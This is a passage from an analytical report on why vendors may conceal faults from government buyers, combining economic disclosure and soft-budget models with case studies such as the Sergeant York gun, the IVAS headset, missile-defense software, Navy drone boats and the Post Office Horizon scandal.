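Even if a vendor hands over everything, the agency may not be well informed. Milgrom finds that when a buyer can absorb only a limited number of results, the salesman shows the best ones. For example, a vendor might have tested its damage model in 20 conditions when an official has time to study only five. The vendor presents its five best scores, the lowest of which is 94 percent. A skeptical official can infer that the model scored no better than 94 percent in the other 15 conditions, but can't tell whether the worst score was 93 percent or 40 percent.

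Finally, the buyer has to be skeptical. In the economic analysis *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure*, some consumers always buy as if the product were very safe, and even a small fraction of them reduces firms' incentive to disclose. The Defense Department's January 2026 strategy requires deployment of new models within 30 days of their release. An office under that order may have to behave like one of these consumers, whatever its staff privately think.

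Grossman suggests warranties for cases where quality is hard to describe but failure is easy to see. If the seller covers the buyer's whole loss from a breakdown, the buyer no longer needs to know how likely a breakdown is, and a seller who offers less makes buyers suspicious. This would work better for an engine than for a damage map, because an agency may never learn about the wrecked homes that the map missed.

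### Reasons not to look

The vendor in the example knew about its fault, but it could have avoided having to decide whether to report it by never running the test that revealed it. If the buyer then finds the fault, the vendor still pays for the repair and may lose the sale, but it has concealed nothing and presumably owes no penalty. With the other values unchanged, not knowing about the fault is worth $82.2 million to the vendor, slightly more than knowingly hiding it and much more than reporting it.

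A duty to report known faults can give a vendor more reason not to test for them. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) describe as paradoxical their result that a seller will decline to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. When disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller has tested and is hiding a bad result, so the seller gains little by staying ignorant. When sellers must disclose what they know, silence suggests that the seller doesn't know the product's quality, and buyers treat it as average.

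Polinsky and Shavell add that testing costs money, and costs some firms more than others. Firms test more when they can withhold bad results, so a duty to disclose makes them tell buyers more of what they know but also leads them to learn less. Society can be better off with or without such a duty.

In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) finds that sellers have more incentive to gather information when they have no duty to disclose it. In that model, however, sellers without the duty spend too much on gathering information, and imposing the duty is an improvement. This makes the paper an awkward source for the claim that sellers test too little.

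That conclusion depends on what the parties know at the start. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, explain that Shavell's buyer and seller begin equally well informed, and change this assumption. In their example, a homeowner suspects, after ten years in a house, that there is water under the foundations. The owner could hire a surveyor, but would then have to disclose the report. An owner with strong suspicions may prefer to sell the house as an ordinary one without finding out. This seems closer to the position of an AI company whose engineers suspect a problem with mobile homes but have no measurements.

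Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a duty to disclose that begins only after the parties sign. It gives sellers more reason to investigate than a duty before signing, though less than no duty at all, and it can be the best of the three rules when the buyer can use bad news to make repairs. They note that it works only if the contract doesn't let the buyer cancel on hearing the news. A guaranteed purchase works the same way. The vendor can report faults without losing the sale, but the buyer can use the information only to repair the product, not to reject it.

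Liability can also change the vendor's calculation. Polinsky and Shavell find that making disclosure mandatory has no effect if a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was, because customers expect full compensation. In the example with a buyer who is free to leave, the expected liability *eL* would have to rise from $6 million to $25 million before reporting paid.

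Tougher penalties may not always lead vendors to report more faults. In the model above, raising *d* or *P* always favors reporting, but *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) finds that a seller can disclose less often as damages or the odds of being caught increase. One plausible reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more to a seller who says nothing. The effect may be weaker in government procurement, where prices are set differently from those in an open market.

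### Why sponsors keep paying

A buyer can also guarantee a purchase without meaning to. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show how this happens with a bank and an entrepreneur. A good project finishes in one stage and a poor one needs two, but the bank can't tell them apart until it has paid for the first stage.

Suppose each stage costs $100 million and a poor project takes two stages to return $130 million. The bank would not knowingly fund such a project, because it would spend $200 million to get $130 million. But once it has spent the first $100 million, it will spend another $100 million to get $130 million rather than stop and get nothing. The bank would like to discourage people with poor projects from applying by threatening to stop, but they don't believe the threat and apply anyway.

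The bank loses because it cannot bind itself in advance, not because it falls for the sunk-cost fallacy. It ignores the money it has already spent, as economists say it should, and each decision is sensible at the time.

Economists call this a soft budget constraint, János Kornai's term for the situation of state enterprises in socialist economies, which knew that the government would cover their losses. A survey, *Soft Budget Constraint Theories*, links the problem in those economies to firms' ability to renegotiate their financial plans afterward and their close administrative relationships with the authorities that funded them. A large defense program with one supplier can easily have both. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that the problem is worse when the funder tries to maximize the benefit to society rather than its own profit, as a public agency is supposed to.

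One remedy is to divide the money among several lenders. If the first bank can afford only one stage, it has to persuade a second bank to pay for the next, and the second bank can't see how well the first has supervised the project. The first bank has to share the benefits of its supervision, so it supervises less and the project is worth less. If the expected return on the second stage falls from $130 million to $90 million, nobody will pay for it, so people with poor projects don't apply. But good projects that take a long time may lose their funding too.

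In the disclosure model, a soft budget reduces *r* and *s*, so a vendor has less to fear from admitting a fault. But it also attracts vendors with weak products, who might have been deterred by a credible threat to cancel or a demanding test before the award. A buyer that can't cancel may therefore get honest reports more often but end up with worse systems.

### Progress that only the vendor can see

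Between signing and delivery, an agency often has to rely on the vendor's own account of how the work is going. If the agency cancels any project that hasn't reported progress by a certain date, a vendor that has made no progress will falsely report some to avoid cancellation.

Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, work out a contract that avoids this. A contractor has to make two breakthroughs in sequence. Everyone can see the second, which completes the project, but only the contractor can see the first. The contractor can also secretly divert money instead of working.

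A single final deadline works badly, because a contractor who still hasn't made the first breakthrough as the date approaches gives up and starts diverting money. In the best contract, the sponsor guarantees funding up to a "soft deadline" and then asks whether the contractor has made the first breakthrough. If the contractor says yes, the sponsor sets a fairly short, hard deadline for finishing. If the answer is no, the project goes on probation, and the sponsor may cancel it at any random moment until the contractor reports progress.

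Under this contract, a contractor who reports the first breakthrough has only a short time to make the second. Lying is unattractive because the contractor would then have to make both in that time. A contractor who truthfully reports no breakthrough isn't dismissed immediately and may get more time. One who has made the breakthrough would rather report it than risk a random cancellation. The sponsor can therefore learn the truth without checking the reports.

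Green and Taylor also find that the sponsor benefits from a small reporting burden, such as paperwork, and from making the first stage moderately harder than the second. Keeping the contractor ignorant of its own progress does not help, so this finding gives a buyer no reason to discourage its vendor from testing.

The result applies only partly to AI. Green and Taylor assume that the project is a good one and that everyone can recognize a finished product. An agency buying AI may doubt both, since software can look finished while its failure rate is still unknown. A short deadline for delivering a "reliable" damage model would mean little without a test that the vendor didn't control.

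The sponsor also has to be willing to cancel at random. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly does this, although they note that some US research agencies are vague about what happens when a progress report is late. Feng, Westerfield and colleagues study projects that suffer setbacks and find that a sponsor unable to commit to random cancellation gives the contractor more time, which again makes the budget soft.

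### When officials would rather not know

In all these models the buyer is a single person who wants to know the truth. A vendor to a government agency may report a fault to the officials who run the program, and those officials may have their own reasons to keep it quiet.

Dewatripont and Maskin assume that entrepreneurs get private benefits from running a project, such as perks, experience and reputation, and that these are larger if the project continues. A program manager in a government agency is in a similar position, and may have promised a deployment date or fought to keep the budget from going to another program.

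The disclosure model can be adapted to such an official. Suppose the program's survival is worth 100 units to the manager's career, and the manager pays for neither the repair nor the liability. With the same odds as before, passing the vendor's report up the chain is worth 70, while keeping it quiet is worth 88 minus a fifth of the personal penalty for being discovered. That penalty would have to exceed 90, nearly the full value of the program to the manager, before reporting became the better choice. A manager who expects to change posts within two years may not worry about the penalty at all.

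A vendor can mention a fault to a sympathetic program manager, who is unlikely to cancel anything, and later say truthfully that it told the customer. But the people who decide on the next award may never hear of the fault.

Direct evidence of how often this happens is hard to find. Green and Taylor cite a 2006 survey of software practitioners in which 86 percent had encountered false reporting, most often in estimates and status reports. Developers at the bottom of the hierarchy often knew about the lying when their managers didn't. The figure doesn't show how common false reports are, because it counts everyone who had ever encountered one, and the survey covered software work in general rather than government programs. But it suggests that bad news can fail to reach managers within an organization, as well as a vendor's customers.

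Information about faults can also be lost without anyone hiding it. FEMA's staff, for example, kept no record of the suggestions they gave their vendor. Motives are harder to determine in older cases such as the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that the US Army kept buying in the 1980s despite poor test results.

Officials' incentives can change when a new manager takes over a program. The new manager has little reputation invested in it and, at least for the first few months, can blame any faults on the previous manager. A vendor with faults to report might get its fairest hearing then, and that might also be a good time for an agency to ask what is wrong with a system.

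## What happened when defense departments bought before testing?

A vendor seems most likely to keep quiet about a fault when a large order is close and the buyer can still refuse it. Four American military purchases offer some evidence of whether this happens. In each, officials committed money before the system had been tested realistically, and serious faults emerged later. The vendor may have concealed a fault, officials may have known about it and expected to overcome it, or nobody may have looked for it. The evidence of official optimism is much stronger than the evidence of concealment.

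### The Sergeant York

In February 1977 the US Army began a program to buy a gun that could protect forces near the front line from helicopters and attack aircraft. The weapon, called the Sergeant York, had a crew of three and used a radar and a computer to aim its twin 40-millimeter guns. It was much simpler than today's AI, but it also had to identify targets, and it sometimes misidentified them. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the Army planned to buy 614 for $4.04 billion and to have the first ready for service in about six and a half years.

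To save time, the Army left the design to two competing companies, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, for 29 months. Officials held a two-day review at each company every quarter and otherwise relied on the companies' reports. Both companies had to use proven components, including an existing tank chassis, so the Army expected the main task to be fitting the components together.

This was harder than the Army had expected, and both prototypes arrived in 1980 with many shortcomings. GAO had already advised delaying the choice of a winner, because the durability tests would come only afterward. The Defense Department replied that its engineers expected the two guns to be about equally durable, and that it needed the time and money elsewhere.

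In May 1981 Ford won a contract to finish developing the gun, with three options for production at fixed prices. The Army could order 50 guns in May 1982, 96 a year later and 130 (later cut to 117) the year after that. Each option came due on a set date, regardless of how the gun had performed in tests by then.

These options discouraged the Army from waiting, although an option normally leaves the buyer free to do so. The target price worked out at about $7.0 million per gun for the first 50 and $4.6 million for the next 96, and Army officials argued that delay would waste a favorable deal. GAO concluded that they gave this too much weight when the gun still had serious technical problems.

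By the first date, an Army check test had shown that Ford had not corrected all the faults found during the competition. Officials exercised the option anyway, reasoning that the gun met most of its requirements and was making enough progress. The Army then delayed a seven-month test of reliability and durability to give Ford time to upgrade its prototype. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready, the Army's testers judged it unsuitable and stopped.

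In January 1983, GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* recommended that a senior Army official receive a written assessment of reliability before the second option came due. In response to GAO's warnings, the department said that the technical risks did not justify a delay. The Army ordered the next 96 guns that year.

Congress had little chance of learning how badly the tests were going. In Senate testimony, GAO official Connor (1984) described a test in which the Army planned to drive the gun 4,000 miles and fire 15,000 rounds. The gun fired only about 3,600 rounds before time ran out, and it traveled less than 300 miles because its subsystems failed so often. The data sheet for Congress noted only that the Army had conducted fewer events than planned, without giving the mileage or mentioning the breakdowns.

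This omission may not have been deliberate. Connor also found that several Army groups were testing weapons and reporting their results piecemeal, and that nobody was responsible for interpreting them as a whole.

Ford delivered its first production gun in March 1984, about five months late. A senior defense official then refused to let the Army exercise the third option without solid test results. The Army arranged a five-day trial with three guns that July, and Ford handled the maintenance, repairs and data processing. The trial was too small and unrealistic to settle anything, so Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed further orders until after a proper operational test.

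The decisive results came in 1985, when the gun met 141 of the 163 requirements tested, or 87 percent, in a six-month specification test. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 unmet requirements particularly significant. For example, the gun's power and actuation subsystem averaged 36 hours between failures, while the contract required 260.

The operational test, from April to June, was the first attempt to see how the gun would perform in battlefield-like conditions. Aircraft attacked a force defended by either the Sergeant York or the older Vulcan gun. The Army had decided that the new gun would count as effective if it reduced the force's losses by 27 to 36 percent compared with the Vulcan. Helicopters stayed beyond the Sergeant York's range and inflicted heavy losses. The gun was also available at most 64 percent of the time, against a requirement of 90 percent. The Army's testers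 put the figure at 33 percent when they included waits for parts and administrative delays.

Within the Army, each higher office judged the gun more favorably. The center that first analyzed the trials found it ineffective. The Army's testing agency then excluded some trials because it judged that the aircraft had posed no threat, and concluded that the gun had met the criteria, though it acknowledged their limitations. The Army Secretary's office found the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention those limitations. The department told GAO that this was normal because later evaluators had more and better information. But the Defense Department's new testing office, which Congress had created in 1983, examined the same data and found the gun ineffective in its mission and unsuitable for combat.

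Weinberger accepted the testing office's view and canceled the program on August 27, 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 guns. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Drops Gun After Seven Years and $1.8 Billion* quotes his explanation: "The system didn't work well enough."

This was mainly official optimism. The Army's testers had reported serious problems since the competition, and GAO had warned the department repeatedly. Nothing in GAO's account suggests that Ford hid a fault, and Ford's own assessment in 1984 listed three of 26 specifications as unmet or only partly met. But for years nobody examined whether the gun could protect troops from helicopters, which was the most important question, because the Army had postponed realistic testing until the guns were in production.

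The secrecy meant to speed up the program also slowed it down. In 1978 the project manager warned that there might be too little information to justify the program's funding. The lack of performance data later contributed to the loss of the first year's production money, which delayed the production decision by 18 months.

### Why the warranty did not help

Standard warranties at the time covered only workmanship, but Ford's also required the company to fix defects in the design and in how the components worked together, at no extra charge to the Army. The Army counted on this warranty to make an early purchase safe.

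The warranty covered only failures to meet the contract's detailed specification under the controlled conditions of a specification test, not poor performance in an operational test. The Army could have required Ford to correct the 22 unmet specifications, but it could not have required Ford to fix a gun that met its specification and still failed to protect anyone. A warranty like this gives a vendor a reason to report a pump that breaks too often, but not a radar that works on the test range and fails in battle.

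Weinberger suggested that the cannon had never had enough range to hit Soviet helicopters carrying modern missiles. After the cancellation, Ford maintained that the gun had met the "contractual specification requirements established by the Army," the Los Angeles Times reported. That claim conflicts with the Army's count of 22 failures, but even a gun with no failures would probably have lacked the range to hit the helicopters.

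The contract had some benefits. GAO found that the fixed prices kept costs unusually stable, and thought a gun built to its specification would probably perform somewhat better in the field. Even with its delays, the Sergeant York would have reached service about ten years after the program began, while seven Army weapons bought more conventionally averaged nearly 12.

### A headset without a pass mark

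The Army made a different mistake with the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), Microsoft goggles that overlay tactical information on a soldier's view. It repeatedly asked soldiers about the goggles but never decided how negative their feedback would have to be for it to stop buying them.

Soldiers tried successive versions of the Army's goggles in a series of large trials and filled in surveys afterward. Program officials called user acceptance a core measure of progress, but the Defense Department inspector general's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022) found that they had set no minimum level for it. By then the Army had awarded a production agreement worth up to $21.88 billion, and the initial operational test was still to come. The auditors warned that the Army could spend the whole sum on goggles that soldiers might not want to use. Congress withheld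 $350 million of the purchase money until the test was complete.

The Army objected that $21.88 billion was a ten-year ceiling that included possible sales to other services and foreign militaries. It also argued that soldiers' acceptance is a poor basis for deciding whether to produce equipment, because tired soldiers in bad weather may dislike anything unfamiliar. It noted that soldiers had been slow to accept night-vision goggles, machine guns and the vehicles that replaced horses. The auditors replied that the Army might still spend the full amount, and that each program could set a minimum level of acceptance suited to its own equipment.

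The Army was right about the ceiling, since it spent about $1.8 billion on the whole program, less than a tenth of the maximum. Its argument about acceptance is weaker, because it could have set a low pass mark to allow for soldiers' dislike of new equipment, or tested whether the goggles helped them fight. The department's testing office measured this in 2022. Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them* reports that soldiers wearing the first version hit fewer targets, and engaged them more slowly, than with their existing equipment. Some also had headaches, eye strain or motion sickness.

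GAO reported in June 2026 that nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions would go into storage, though the Army may use some for testing. The Army told Task & Purpose that the units' operational reliability was "not acceptable." It had finished buying them before it decided not to issue them to troops. A third version was more reliable but too expensive to produce in large numbers, although some soldiers have used it at the US-Mexico border. The Army has since begun a successor program, for which another company, Anduril, is developing a prototype.

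Officials were optimistic in this case too. Microsoft could hardly have hidden the headaches from the soldiers who had them, and surveys gave officials a record of what users thought. Officials also had an earlier warning in 2020, when the Defense Department's research office rated the technology's risk as high, although an Army engineering command considered it mature. Two years later, program officials told DoD OIG they were very confident that the next trial would show they had solved most of the problems. The auditors pointed out that there would be little time to fix any new problems before the operational test.

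### The missile-defense software

An insider accused the vendor of concealment in only one of the four cases. In the 1990s, the Defense Department paid rival teams to develop a "kill vehicle" that would destroy an enemy warhead by hitting it in space. TRW, a subcontractor on a team led first by Rockwell and later by Boeing, wrote the software meant to tell a warhead from the decoys around it by their infrared signals. The department planned to keep only one design and, according to GAO, had until February 1999 to choose between Boeing's and Raytheon's. Until then, TRW's team was competing for a large award that it could still lose.

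Nira Schwartz, a senior engineer, joined TRW in September 1995 and helped evaluate a planned enhancement to the software. In February 1996, Schwartz told the company that the enhancement had failed in tests and demanded that it inform Rockwell and the department. TRW fired Schwartz the following month. Schwartz then sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims for money. Schwartz later added accusations about the basic software and a June 1997 flight test.

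That flight carried Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and several decoys. TRW later ran its software on the recorded signals. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) lists what the companies then put in writing and when.

| Date | What the companies reported |
|---|---|
| August 13, 1997 | The sensor detected the objects, and the software picked out the mock warhead |
| August 22, 1997 | The sensor's performance was "excellent," but it did not cool properly, its power supply created noise and it raised many false alarms |
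| December 11, 1997 | The sensor was less likely than expected to detect objects, its calibration in flight was inconsistent, and the software raised the rank of one object near the end |
| April 1, 1998 | The claim about picking out the warhead rested on about one-third of the signals, and a module for filling gaps in the data had not worked as designed |

The last qualification the companies put in writing was the most important one, that TRW had used only a third of the signals. They did so more than seven months after claiming success, in reply to questions from the project office, its technical adviser and criminal investigators. But officials told GAO that the companies had explained all these problems to them in person in late August 1997, though nobody could produce a record of it.

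How to classify the case depends largely on whether those conversations took place. If they did, the companies told their customer promptly, and officials decided not to pass the news on. The project office's deputy manager said the office did not tell others in the department because it was responsible for the contract. The office considered the problems typical of an early test and easy to correct. If the conversations did not take place, the companies let their customer believe for months in a result based on a third of the data.

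GAO concluded that the written reports, taken together, disclosed the key results and limitations, although words such as "excellent" could mislead. Ghosroy (2005), the lead technical analyst on GAO's review, disagreed in a letter to Representative Howard Berman, who had requested the review with Senator Charles Grassley. Ghosroy argued that the August meeting had probably never happened, because the companies did not recall it and a key participant was meeting investigators on one of the suggested dates. Ghosroy also objected that Berman had asked whether TRW falsified or covered up data, but GAO had answered whether the companies disclosed the key results.

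This is one person's account, written more than three years after the report. Ghosroy had agreed to the report's publication, and GAO's inspector general later found only procedural lapses, though Ghosroy considered that review too narrow. The change of question still matters, because a company that eventually discloses a weakness may have misled its customer before then.

Two outside groups had tried to find out whether the software worked. Nichols Research, the project office's technical adviser, ran it on 48 simulated attacks and found that it met its requirements in 45. But the simulated attacks were simple, and Nichols gave the software nearly perfect information about what the warhead and decoys would look like. Nichols did not test it on the real flight data, although its engineers said this would take only two weeks once they had everything they needed.

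The other group, a team from federally funded research centers, did use flight data and got essentially the same result as TRW. But it used signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, from the same third of the flight. The team also considered the software fragile because it could fail if the real objects didn't look as expected. GAO found that neither group had proved or disproved TRW's claim. The Justice Department still relied mainly on the two groups' reports when it declined to join Schwartz's lawsuit in March 1999.

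Schwartz alleged that TRW had left out the final seconds of the flight because the software chose a decoy instead of the warhead during that time. TRW's 1998 report covered a few more seconds than its earlier one, and in those seconds a decoy began to rise in the ranking, although the warhead stayed first. GAO could not tell what the remaining seconds would have shown.

A second GAO report of 2002, also titled *Missile Defense*, covered allegations by Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Postol claimed that the companies and the program office had tampered with the data, and that the office had used fewer decoys in later tests to hide the sensor's weakness. Program officials said they had followed the advice of an independent panel, which thought early tests should focus on the difficult task of hitting a warhead at all. That is a sensible way to develop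 a weapon, but it meant the later tests provided much less information about decoys. GAO noted that nobody had independently verified the companies' claims about telling warheads from decoys.

The dispute continued after Boeing, which had become the overall manager of the missile-defense program in 1998, chose Raytheon's kill vehicle over its own. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that the Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's findings irrelevant for that reason, and that GAO found no fraud. Schwartz continued the lawsuit alone. In February 2003, Berman and Grassley warned the attorney general against misusing the state secrets privilege in the case, according to the Office of Congressman Howard Berman. The privilege allows the government to withhold evidence on security grounds.

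Unlike the evidence on the Sergeant York and IVAS, this evidence leaves open the possibility of concealment, though it does not establish it. The competition also made it harder for officials to find out for themselves. They had to avoid helping one contractor more than the other, so they described their role as "insight" into the work rather than oversight of it.

### The Navy's drone boats

The Navy was present when its autonomous boats failed, so the vendors could not have hidden the failures from it. During a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters, which obtained videos of the crash, reported that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized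 the boat towing it, and rescuers had to pull the captain from the water.

The Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was producing dozens of boats a month. Saronic had earned at least $20 million from prototype agreements. In April, three months before the collision, the Navy office buying the boats had called a demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats "a major step forward."

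A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that a mix of software failures and human error caused both accidents. One problem was poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. If that is right, the boats shared a weakness with the Sergeant York, whose proven components did not work well together. A vendor that tests only its own part can truthfully report that it found nothing wrong. The case therefore seems closest to one in which nobody checked the whole system in realistic conditions, though the Navy's praise in April suggests some optimism as well.

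The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment on the accidents. The Defense Department paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the autonomy software, according to two of Reuters' sources. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product. A Pentagon spokesperson called the tests part of a "competitive and iterative approach." That defense is fair up to a point, since a collision in a test is a cheap way to find a fault, and installing new software in finished boats is easier than fitting a longer-range cannon to finished guns. But the public knows about the collision only because people leaked it, and the only explanation of its cause comes from an anonymous source.

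The boats did better in 2026. Novelly (2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*) reported that a Saronic boat had rescued the crew of a downed helicopter. One rescue is good evidence that the boat is capable, but it doesn't establish a failure rate. A week later, Ceder (2026, *US Navy must improve process for developing autonomous systems, watchdog says*) reported that GAO had advised the Navy to improve how it develops autonomous systems.

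The Navy has meanwhile moved on to larger vessels. In September 2026 it chose three companies to build 30 medium-sized drone ships for around $40 million each (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*), or about $1.2 billion in total. The Navy has "persistently struggled" in this area, according to *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (Trevithick, 2026). *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys* (Seck, 2026) reported a first deployment only a month later, so the Navy probably had little experience of using such ships on deployment when it ordered them.

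### Building while testing

The Army bought the Sergeant York with deliberate concurrency, which means producing a system while still developing and testing it. This can save years if the tests go well, but if they reveal a fault, the units already delivered have it too.

The Navy's Constellation-class frigate is a recent example. The Navy exercised options worth over $3.4 billion to build six ships before completing their basic and functional design. In November 2025, after slow progress and uncertain costs, it announced it was ending work on four of them. GAO reports that the other two were still under construction, but that officials were reviewing what capability, if any, they would provide. The Navy could see that the design was unfinished, so nobody had to conceal anything for the purchase to go ahead.

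The Defense Department also began fielding its missile defense system before testing was complete. In August 2000, the department's testing office made 50 recommendations for testing the system, including flights over a wider range of routes. GAO's *Missile Defense*, a 2004 update, found that the department was addressing most of the flight-testing recommendations but would not complete many of them before fielding began that September.

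Concurrency can also give a vendor more reason to stay silent, because a repair becomes more expensive with every unit built. In the earlier disclosure model, a vendor with a guaranteed purchase hides a fault if the repair would cost it more than $8.5 million. Suppose that a repair costs $100,000 per gun and the vendor has to pay, as Ford did under its warranty. The vendor would do better to report the fault if it had built only the Army's first 50 guns, which would cost $5 million to repair, but to hide it if it had built all 146 guns in the first two orders, which would cost $14.6 million. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a buyer is most likely to hear about a fault before production gets far.

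### A fast program that succeeded

These cases are a biased sample because auditors and journalists mostly investigate purchases that go wrong. All four are American, and the Sergeant York and TRW's software predate modern machine learning.

The sources may also make official optimism look more common, relative to concealment, than it is. Auditors can usually read an agency's test reports and memoranda, but they see much less of what a vendor's engineers tell one another. These records would not include a fault that a vendor hid successfully.

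Some fast programs succeed. The Army bought the Multiple Launch Rocket System, a mobile launcher for artillery rockets, in much the same way as the Sergeant York and at about the same time. Companies competed to develop it over 32 months. The Army then ran one combined test and gave the winner a contract to finish the design and begin limited production, with options to produce more. The launcher entered service in March 1983, just over six years after the program began and only four months late.

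In a limited comparison of the two programs, GAO found several differences. The launcher was a simpler weapon, with no radar and no need to find individual targets or hit moving ones. The Army had also set aside time for a final operational test of production launchers before deciding on full production, while the original plan for the Sergeant York put that test after the decision.

The launcher also had reliability and accuracy problems, and the Army began full production without waiting for solutions. But officials had measured its reliability and knew it was only 1 percent below the minimum. GAO did not establish why the Army had treated the two weapons differently, though it thought the small shortfall and a second operational test might have given officials more confidence.

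It is hard to say how much of the launcher's success came from better testing and how much from an easier task. An AI system that must find and identify its own targets has a task more like the Sergeant York's.

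## What happened when civilian agencies bought unproven software and AI?

A British public inquiry found that some of the vendor's employees knew of serious faults in Horizon, an accounting system, before the Post Office began installing it across its branches in 1999. Most of the military audits did not obtain evidence of what vendors' staff knew. Other civilian agencies bought bad systems without anyone hiding information from them. In Canada, the buyer's own managers knew that a new payroll system had critical weaknesses and launched it anyway.

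Most of these systems were conventional software, but several failed in a way that is also common in AI, by producing wrong results that looked normal.

### Horizon before acceptance

In 1996 ICL Pathway, a subsidiary of the computer company ICL, won a contract to computerize 19,000 post offices and automate benefit payments to 28 million people. ICL Pathway told a parliamentary committee that installation was due to finish by the end of 1998. The company would pay to design and build the system, then earn a fee for each transaction. ICL was later renamed Fujitsu Services, and the inquiry calls the vendor Fujitsu throughout.

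By May 1999 the project was three years late and running in only 250 offices, according to The Independent. The government dropped benefit payments from the project but let the rest of the contract run until 2005. It also revised the terms so that payment no longer depended on the volume of business, according to a second report in The Independent.

Canceling the whole project would have been awkward. Computer Weekly reports that in 1998, after the ambassador met Fujitsu executives, the British embassy in Tokyo warned London that cancellation could lead to the loss of British jobs and trade. The project had also been expensive. The Post Office charged £571 million to its accounts and ICL £180 million, according to the UK National Audit Office's *The cancellation of the benefits payment card project*.

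Fujitsu already had evidence that the software was poor. In August 1998 it had set up a task force to reduce a backlog of defects in the program that recorded sales and fed each branch's accounts, and the task force found "significant deficiencies" in the product's code and design. A lawyer put this to Terence Austin, Fujitsu's former systems program director, at the hearing transcribed in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *27 October 2022* (2022). Austin replied that auditors are not technical people, but the lawyer pointed out that a development manager had also worked on the report.

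The two sides dispute how much of this reached the Post Office. The Post Office argues in its closing submissions on this phase of the inquiry that Fujitsu refused to share detailed designs, saying the original financing deal gave the buyer no right to them. Post Office staff couldn't see the internal defect log either, and in mid-1999 they had only a 14-entry extract of the helpdesk records. The Post Office also infers that Fujitsu didn't provide some design documents because nobody had written them.

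The Post Office has an obvious reason to blame its vendor, Fujitsu, but some of the evidence that it had access to the defect log was weak. Fujitsu's commercial and finance director had written that the Post Office had access, then conceded under questioning that there was no basis for saying it had general access. A development manager made a similar claim because the log contained the name of a supposed Post Office representative, but according to the Post Office, that person worked for Fujitsu.

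Even without the log, the Post Office had warnings from its branches. During a live trial of Horizon in about 300 offices in 1999, feedback to the Post Office described "difficulties and trauma" among subpostmasters trying to balance their accounts, Computer Weekly reports. Subpostmasters run branches under contract, and the Post Office held them liable for money missing from those accounts.

### "Deemed" acceptance

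On August 20, 1999, the Post Office and its vendor agreed that Horizon had not achieved acceptance. They also agreed to retest only certain parts of the system and to let only certain faults count against it.

Five weeks later, Post Office Counters Ltd and the vendor, ICL Pathway, signed another contract, the *Second Supplemental Agreement* (1999). It stated that acceptance "shall be deemed to have been achieved" and allowed national installation to go ahead, although 13 incidents from the acceptance tests were still open. One, number 376, concerned accounting integrity, meaning whether a branch's accounts matched its individual transactions. ICL Pathway promised to use "reasonable endeavours" to resolve the incidents.

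The vendor's first progress payment was £90 million, or £80 million if it had installed Horizon in 1,600 to 1,799 offices by mid-November. Under the 1996 deal it would have earned money only when people used the system, but now it was paid for installing it. The inquiry's technical expert calls the acceptance incidents "a gating issue" for the vendor's financial success (Cipione, 2022, *Expert Witness Report of Charles Cipione*).

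The Post Office did get some sensible protections. It could delay the next stage of installation, due in January 2000, if the vendor missed certain targets. Every week the Post Office would rebuild the branch accounts from individual transactions and compare them with Horizon's. The vendor would pay £228,000 for this work, plus £229 for each discrepancy reported to it.

These protections were weaker than they look. The vendor would have had to pay for about 350,000 discrepancies to lose as much as it gained from an £80 million payment. The weekly comparison could also end once the vendor had installed its own automatic check and the Post Office had gone four weeks without finding anything that this check had missed. The vendor agreed to cover losses that the Post Office suffered before the automatic check was in place, but not losses suffered by subpostmasters.

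### What the inquiry has found

Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters and branch staff in England and Wales based on Horizon's figures, which it presented as wholly reliable. In the first volume of its report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) concludes that courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people across the UK and that the Post Office held thousands responsible for losses that never happened. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and that 13 victims died by suicide.

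The inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show gains and losses that weren't real. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known this. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" for as long as it used the first version of Horizon, which it replaced in 2010.

The detailed evidence for these findings is still to come. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the other five volumes were "some months away" and that letters had gone out to people criticized in two of them. Police were focusing on 15 suspects at the start of December, according to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

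The Post Office has apologized, and its chair, Railton, says in *We apologise unreservedly* that compensation schemes have paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people.

Horizon is the best evidence so far for the worry that vendors hide faults. The disclosure model predicts that a vendor will stay silent about faults when a large payment is close and the buyer can still refuse. Fujitsu was in that position in late summer 1999. But the inquiry has not yet explained how far up the company people knew about the faults, or who decided what to tell the customer.

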